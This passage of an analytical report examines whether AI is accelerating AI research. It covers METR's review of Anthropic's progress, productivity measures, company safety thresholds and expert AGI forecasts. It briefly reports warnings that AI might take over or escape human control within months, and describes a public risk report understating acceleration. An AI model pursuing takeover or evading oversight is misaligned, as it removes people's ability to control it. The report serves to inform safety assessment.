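Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it has lasted so long. The timing fits AI better, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Some of Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas. One said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic removed most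 of the reasoning behind that estimate.

METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, the 80% describes October 2026, and AI's share was lower at the start. Either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total acceleration increased during the year. METR gives a single estimate of the rate since October 2025, which fits either case. The second case would be much stronger evidence that the threshold is near.

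Outside economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis, cited in Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can increase its spending on staff, data and experiments without increasing training compute any faster than before. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. If they are right about spending, part of the acceleration depends on budget growth that can't keep speeding up forever.

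### Why 12-fold productivity doesn't mean 12-fold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about 6 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

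People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but the trial still shows how wrong such guesses can be.

METR's twofold estimate could be right even if the answers are accurate. Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI: 55 days of work that AI makes 12 times faster, and 45 days of waiting for experiments to finish. With AI, the project takes 45 days plus 55/12, or about 50 days, so the company does research twice as fast even though its staff work 12 times as fast. If staff worked only six times as fast, the project would take about 54 days, so doubling their speed from there saves less than five days.

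Employees may also be counting work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. If someone uses Claude to test ten ideas instead of only the best one, they have done ten times as much testing, but the other nine were probably less promising.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

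Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implies for productivity. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and every standard economic model he tried then implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. In a simple version, coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, and doubling the amount of code multiplies total output by the cube root of 2, so eight times as much code doubles output. If coding accounts for half, output rises 2.8-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and his assumption about code is hard to defend if AI writes longer programs than people do.

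### What it means that METR saw no bottlenecks

METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no evidence that any such limit would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had seen data on experiments that growth modelers don't have, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

But METR isn't confident in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. How reassuring or alarming the result is depends on how often METR would spot a real bottleneck. If we initially put the probability of a bottleneck within a year at 50%, and METR would find 60% of such bottlenecks with no false alarms, its failure to find one lowers that probability to 29%.

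METR's finding also doesn't rule out limits that slow AI progress. Only a severe limit would prevent progress, but a milder one could hold it to twice the old rate when it would otherwise have reached four times that rate. The finding covers only one year at one company, so someone who thinks the self-improvement threshold is two years away could fully accept the finding and still expect a chip shortage to delay reaching the threshold.

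### The companies' own measures

Companies now publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but they count different things.

| Measure | What the company counts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Research that AI leads, Anthropic | Work where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight | Below 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Code per engineer, Anthropic | Lines contributed per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 |
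| Self-reported productivity, Anthropic | Employees' estimates in informal polls | 12-fold in October 2026 |
| Success on internal research tasks, OpenAI | The share of tasks of a given length that agents complete | 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026 |
| Computing power for AI coding, OpenAI | The share of research computing power used for internal AI coding | 100-fold growth in the six months to July 2026 |

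The first measure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's six levels, which run from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads" the work. AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but no part that Anthropic measured has reached AL5.

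The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months can't by itself explain a doubling of progress. If the 26% refers to working time and AI now does that work instantly and without supervision, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the rest. This fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

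The index also doesn't show which tasks AI leads. A company might automate the easiest quarter of its research within months and then need years for the hardest quarter. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

Measures of spending avoid some of these problems, because a company knows how much computing power its agents use. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Neither this number nor OpenAI's 100-fold growth measures how useful the agents' work was. A company could run ten times as many agents because they are ten times as useful or because it has started giving them less valuable jobs. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on AI agents had changed over time, which could help researchers estimate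 the share of spending on AI workers that Cunningham and colleagues needed for their model.

### Naam's evidence from real research tasks

Naam argues that people should look at the work AI does inside companies instead of extending benchmark trends. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for research tasks of different lengths, covering January to July. Google DeepMind released similar figures for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI updated its figures in November with a longer series and a revised method.

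From these data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks, and faults in the AI's tools. The companies' benchmark scores imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

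Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the work. This could account for a factor of ten at the top of the estimated range. Dividing by ten shrinks the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, which AI would close in seven or eight months instead of about 20 at a doubling every four months.

The 80% standard also understates how useful AI may be to a researcher who can check its work. Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes and the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks together put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents at a little over two hours, about eight times longer. A researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result might give an agent a two-hour task that it fails half the time, though even an 80% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks.

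Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose slowly between June and October. If this continued, an AI might reach a time horizon of one working month on the benchmark and still be unable to reliably do a day of real research.

Four months is a short period for testing such a claim, however, because a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling. If agents complete 80% of 16-minute tasks and half of those that take a little over two hours, we estimate that they should complete about 71% of 32-minute tasks. The 80% horizon would then double if success on 32-minute tasks rose from 71% to 80%. Naam had to estimate how many failures weren't the AI's fault, and if the error in that estimate changed between June and October, it could hide much of a doubling.

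The tasks may also have changed. Researchers tend to give better agents harder and vaguer jobs, even when the jobs would take a person just as long, so the success rate for two-hour tasks could stay flat while the agents improved a lot. OpenAI could test this by giving its old and new agents the same sample of real tasks. Until a company does so, we can't tell how much of the slow growth Naam found comes from the agents and how much comes from people giving them harder tasks.

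Naam's figures and METR's conclusion could both be right. A company can do research twice as fast with agents that reliably complete only short tasks, as long as its staff have many such tasks and can combine the results. But the company would still be a long way from automating its research. Naam's evidence therefore counts mainly against an early date for full automation, and is little help in judging whether AI has already sped up research.

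He also criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI and calls its removal of METR's best evidence irresponsible. Anthropic's acceleration is the best documented, but OpenAI and Google have released more detail about how AI performs on real tasks, so outsiders cannot compare the two kinds of evidence at the same company.

### How close companies are to their own thresholds

AI companies have safety policies that require stronger precautions once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets that amount at two years of progress in one year. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post about the company's August 2026 risk report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

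In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the evidence wasn't public, although METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

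In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but did not yet believe the work was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls that rating less convincing than before because the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. A test that every new model passes can't show that a model is still below a dangerous level.

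METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR repeated the calculation with Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97. This is below two, as Anthropic had said, but closer to two than a reader of the public report would have guessed.

After METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that it did so in a filing for its planned public offering, based on both the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but didn't say what it would do. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised to publish the company's own analysis of its progress in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy and what new safety and security measures it would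 take.

The benchmark scores cannot show whether Anthropic crossed the line in October or some months earlier. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives roughly even odds that the true acceleration is above two. The answer also depends on what the company counts. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI alone, which would be below two, but the quoted definition compares total progress with the rate before AI helped, so it also includes other causes. The baseline is uncertain too, because AI was already helping programmers a little in 2024 and 2025.

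The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A company progressing twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

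These thresholds are meant to give companies time to prepare, so there was good reason to set them at levels people can easily recognise, such as a doubling of the old growth rate. But growth could in principle become self-sustaining before it doubles, or still not be self-sustaining at five times the old rate.

### Whether the measurements locate the self-improvement threshold

None of these measurements locates the self-improvement threshold. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but not whether the acceleration could sustain itself. A company could double its pace with a one-time switch to AI assistants and then stay at that pace for years.

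Two companies that are both progressing at twice the old rate today would be hard to tell apart, even if one stayed at that speed and the other doubled its speed every year. The table shows how much each would achieve, in years of progress at the old rate.

| Time from now | Constant speed | Speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.9 |
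| 24 months | 4.0 | 8.7 |

METR's scores from the year since October 2025 were consistent with any acceleration from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. With similar data, an outsider could hardly tell the two companies apart after six months and might only just manage it after a year. By then, the second company would be progressing at four times the old rate.

Even if the curve clearly rose, researchers would still have to separate AI's contribution from other causes, because the second company might be hiring faster or buying more chips for experiments every year. METR tried to do this for one moment with its 80% figure, but that figure doesn't show how AI's contribution changes as models improve.

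A company could measure how much its newest model adds to research by giving it to some randomly chosen research teams, giving others a model from six months earlier, and comparing what they achieve. If it repeated this with each new generation, it would learn whether a given gain in capability was adding more to research than the last one did, and could compare that with how quickly new improvements were getting harder to find. However, the teams with older models would lose time, and good research can take longer than a few weeks to recognise. Discoveries would also spread between teams, making the newer model look less useful than it was.

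## Expert forecasts and their record

Estimating from company measurements when transformative AI will arrive requires judgment. Thousands of people have given dates in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in essays, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### What surveys give as the early date

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. It asks most respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the rest when machines could take over every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents answers from 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents answers from 2,778 surveyed in October 2023.

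The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel, and Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast online and revise it later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, covers Metaculus up to the end of 2024.

| Survey | Date of answers | Event | Early date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2025 | 2061 |
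| AI Impacts | 2016 | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2036 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | First general AI system | 25% by 2027 | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |

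AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives median forecasts of 2042 for automating every task and 2098 for automating every occupation. About 10% of the researchers contacted replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

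Between 2016 and 2023, experts' median date for AI that can do every task moved 14 years earlier, but their 10% date moved two years later. A date only a few years away can't move much earlier, and each year that passes without such AI tends to push it back.

The large gap between the answers to these two supposedly equivalent questions is hard to explain. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both and showing how widely researchers disagree. If we weight the two questions equally, the date by which the 2023 answers imply a 10% chance falls between 2027 and 2037.

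The main Metaculus question requires one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was October 2032. An easier question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot, had a median of August 2028. Neither question's criteria match those for an automated AI researcher, which would need to do much more than pass exams but wouldn't need to assemble a model car.

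The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. For AI that can improve itself with little human help, the figures were 26% and 21%. These are shares of people in a small sample, so we can't read them as probabilities. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI exists today probably also define the term differently.

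### How a median of 2050 leaves room for an early arrival

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the overall median after 2050.

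If the annual chance of arrival doesn't decrease from 2026 to 2039, the 10% date is no earlier than 2032, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is at most about 8%. A typical panel member therefore thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive this decade.

The panel as a whole may still give early arrival more weight than its median suggests, because a median can hide a minority who think it much more likely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts give AGI a 2% chance by 2030 and the other 20 give it 50%. The median is 2%, but the average is almost 12%. Someone with no reason to trust either group more should use the average.

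On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Its superforecasters gave almost 32%.

The definition of AGI also makes the dates later. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so an AI that a company used only for its own research wouldn't count. Most of the panel must also agree that the system qualifies, which could take time.

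Another of the panel's results is easy to misread as an early estimate. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that such answers should not be treated as the probability of the scenario. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel won't choose that scenario. The institute has since corrected the wording of its report.

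### Researchers on automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

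Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics had seen decades of unmet promises about AI, and one said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, which benefit when investors expect it too, while academic culture rewards criticism.

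The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI capable of such research for internal use, so the public might not learn of an early arrival immediately.

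METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* starts from the possibility that agents could match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects much earlier, at mid-2028. Their September paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

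The paper's mid-2028 date depends on METR's time horizons continuing to double about every three months. If we start from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours and use the 89-day doubling time, the horizon reaches six working months in May 2028. With the older seven-month doubling time, it reaches that length in March 2031. The paper doesn't attach a probability to mid-2028, so we can't treat it as a 10% date or a median.

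Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast progress could become once AI does all the research. They assume that software first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Under these assumptions, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. The calculation uses central estimates of the returns to research from three fields of AI. In two of the fields, the 90% range includes values below 1, which would make progress slow down instead.

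The paper also lists obstacles, such as training runs that take months and a shortage of computing power for experiments, and concludes that AI hasn't yet crossed the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Press coverage can be less cautious. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, although he later explains that the authors consider it far from certain.

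### Individual forecasts in 2026

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, but that it could take one to two if progress was accelerating. He thought it was too early to tell which was right, and estimated that AI had made AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's later findings at Anthropic make his shorter estimate, 2027 or 2028, more plausible.

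In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers next year plausible. About three months earlier, also in 2026, he would have said this was probably most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

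Patel's main new argument is based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 it was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Patel thinks this kind of ability suits AI research even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a tireless system that combines existing ideas could be extremely useful to them. He cites a friend at an AI company who thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

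Mathematics may be a misleading guide, though. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may take a large experiment whose result might not hold for bigger models. The transformer example also relies on hindsight, since we now know which of the many ideas available at the time belonged together. Patel's argument is strongest for research that a company can test quickly on small models.

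Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody had deliberately slowed development. His median therefore seems to fall in 2028. He expects superintelligence to follow quickly, because companies would use the automated researchers to build it. He leaves room for later dates mainly because a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the arrival date, and past data are too noisy to rule such changes out.

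In September, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano said in November that AI was on pace for very rapid progress and might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until researchers had much better ways to align and secure AI. This is a striking change of tone, but it doesn't contradict his long-standing expectation of gradual progress, since a gradual speed-up can still be fast.

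### Reasons to expect later dates

Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Sceptics have several distinct reasons.

Some doubt that AI can choose good research problems. Field and colleagues interviewed a PhD student who pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance, and a model trained on typical examples may be especially bad at it. Toby Ord similarly sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved famous problems without those abilities, but this supports his case only if AI research can also make rapid progress without them.

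Others doubt that current methods are enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were sufficient. A reader of Todd's essay disputed the idea that an AI that masters weeks-long tasks will soon master much longer ones. The reader argued that junior programmers can learn to deliver a feature that takes weeks without becoming able to lead a project that takes years.

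A third group accepts that AI may become very capable but expects society to change slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI could be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. Someone who holds this view could accept an early date for automated AI research but reject one for transformative AI.

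These are good reasons for a later median, but they push the 10% date far into the future only if we are very confident in them. Suppose the sceptics' view implies a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and Patel's implies 50%. The combined chance stays below 10% only if we think Patel's view has less than an 18% chance of being right. Many sceptics would accept that, but most haven't said how likely they think they are to be wrong.

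### How far the forecasts share their evidence

The forecasts of late 2026 rely on much of the same evidence, so the experts did not reach similar conclusions entirely independently. Patel and the AI Futures Project both use METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says led many other people to reconsider their dates. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads, as do Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues took their mid-2028 date from METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project's model also uses.

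Some people also contributed to more than one of these works. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with much of the research and writing. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who developed growth models of self-improvement, co-wrote the September paper with others.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* forecasts all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of

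*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts count as 1.2 and twenty still count as only 1.2. With a correlation of 0.3, five count as 2.3 and twenty as 3. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but 0.8 doesn't seem unreasonable for those that rely on METR's findings at Anthropic.

Some early forecasts don't depend on those findings. Christiano gave his September warning two months before METR published them, and the AI Futures Project's 10% dates for an Automated Coder were already in 2027. The METR assessment is important evidence, but repeated citations of it don't add to that evidence.

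Sceptics' opinions aren't independent either. The researchers Field et al. interviewed usually said their colleagues shared their views, so a survey of thousands of academics may contain far fewer independent opinions than respondents.

### Early dates that passed and events that came early

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025, and machines still could not do so that year. Cotra's 2022 forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, and it had not arrived when Patel and Mowshowitz wrote near the end of that year. Neither outcome is surprising, since both events were given only a 10% chance.

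Forecasts of specific achievements have more often been too late. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3%, and even specialists in the field gave only 8.6%. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's newer panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in autumn 2026.

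The panel has also forecast too little growth in METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which implies a doubling time of at least a year and a half. Even METR's older seven-month trend would reach eight hours in 2027. METR's result for Mythos Preview showed no sign of a sharp slowdown, though the experts may have had reasons to expect one.

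Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of benchmark scores for 2024. AI did somewhat worse than predicted on classifying videos and resisting deliberately misleading inputs, but far better on mathematics and general knowledge. The forecasters may have underestimated how much companies would spend. If so, they could still have been right about how much progress each dollar would buy.

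*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. If progress had continued at that rate, AI would have passed human level in autumn 2028 instead of mid-2027. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used. By May 2026, time horizons were only about half a year behind the scenario, while Naam's comparison with real research tasks found a much larger gap.

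On Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020. It had moved to 2031 by December 2024, but by July 2026 it had moved more than a year later. A good forecast should sometimes move later, especially when little has happened. The AI Impacts median has moved earlier in every survey, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. If moves in either direction were equally likely, the chance of three earlier moves in a row would be one in eight. This suggests that the surveyed researchers started with dates that were too late, though three moves aren't enough to be sure.

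### How to score a 10% forecast

A single outcome can't prove a 10% forecast right or wrong, but it can show which of two forecasters did better, because we can compare the probabilities they gave that outcome. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%, so when AI won, the result favoured the specialists by 3.7 to 1. A failure would have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1, so it would take about 20 failures on similar questions to cancel out that one success.

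With enough separate events, we can also check whether the events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 unrelated events a 10% chance each, while a sceptic thinks the right figure is 2%. The forecaster expects five to happen and the sceptic expects one. The chance that two or fewer happen is 11% if the forecaster is right and 92% if the sceptic is right. With only ten events, the test is weak, because there is about a one-in-three chance that none happen even if the forecaster is right.

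Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked against 50 separate events. The AI Impacts date of 2025, Cotra's date of 2026 and the later AI Impacts date of 2027 all refer to roughly the same arrival. All three forecasts would have succeeded if transformative AI had arrived in 2024, and all three will have failed if it doesn't arrive by the end of 2027. Counting that outcome as three failures would exaggerate the evidence against early dates.

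Predictions about intermediate results can be checked sooner than forecasts of transformative AI itself. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, Todd used Anthropic's own index to estimate that the model's 80% time horizon should be about six hours, and he called this a key result to watch. The measured horizon was about half that, which made an acceleration look less likely. By November, METR had found an acceleration at Anthropic, so a forecaster who relied on the horizon alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Either the acceleration became clearer after Mythos Preview, or the time horizon was a poor test for it.

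A forecaster can also predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about when AI will transform society. Patel may be right that AI will continue to improve at mathematics but wrong that the same ability will automate AI research. To test the second claim, he could predict how much faster a company will progress once AI leads half of its research, and METR or another outside group could check his prediction before transformative AI arrives.
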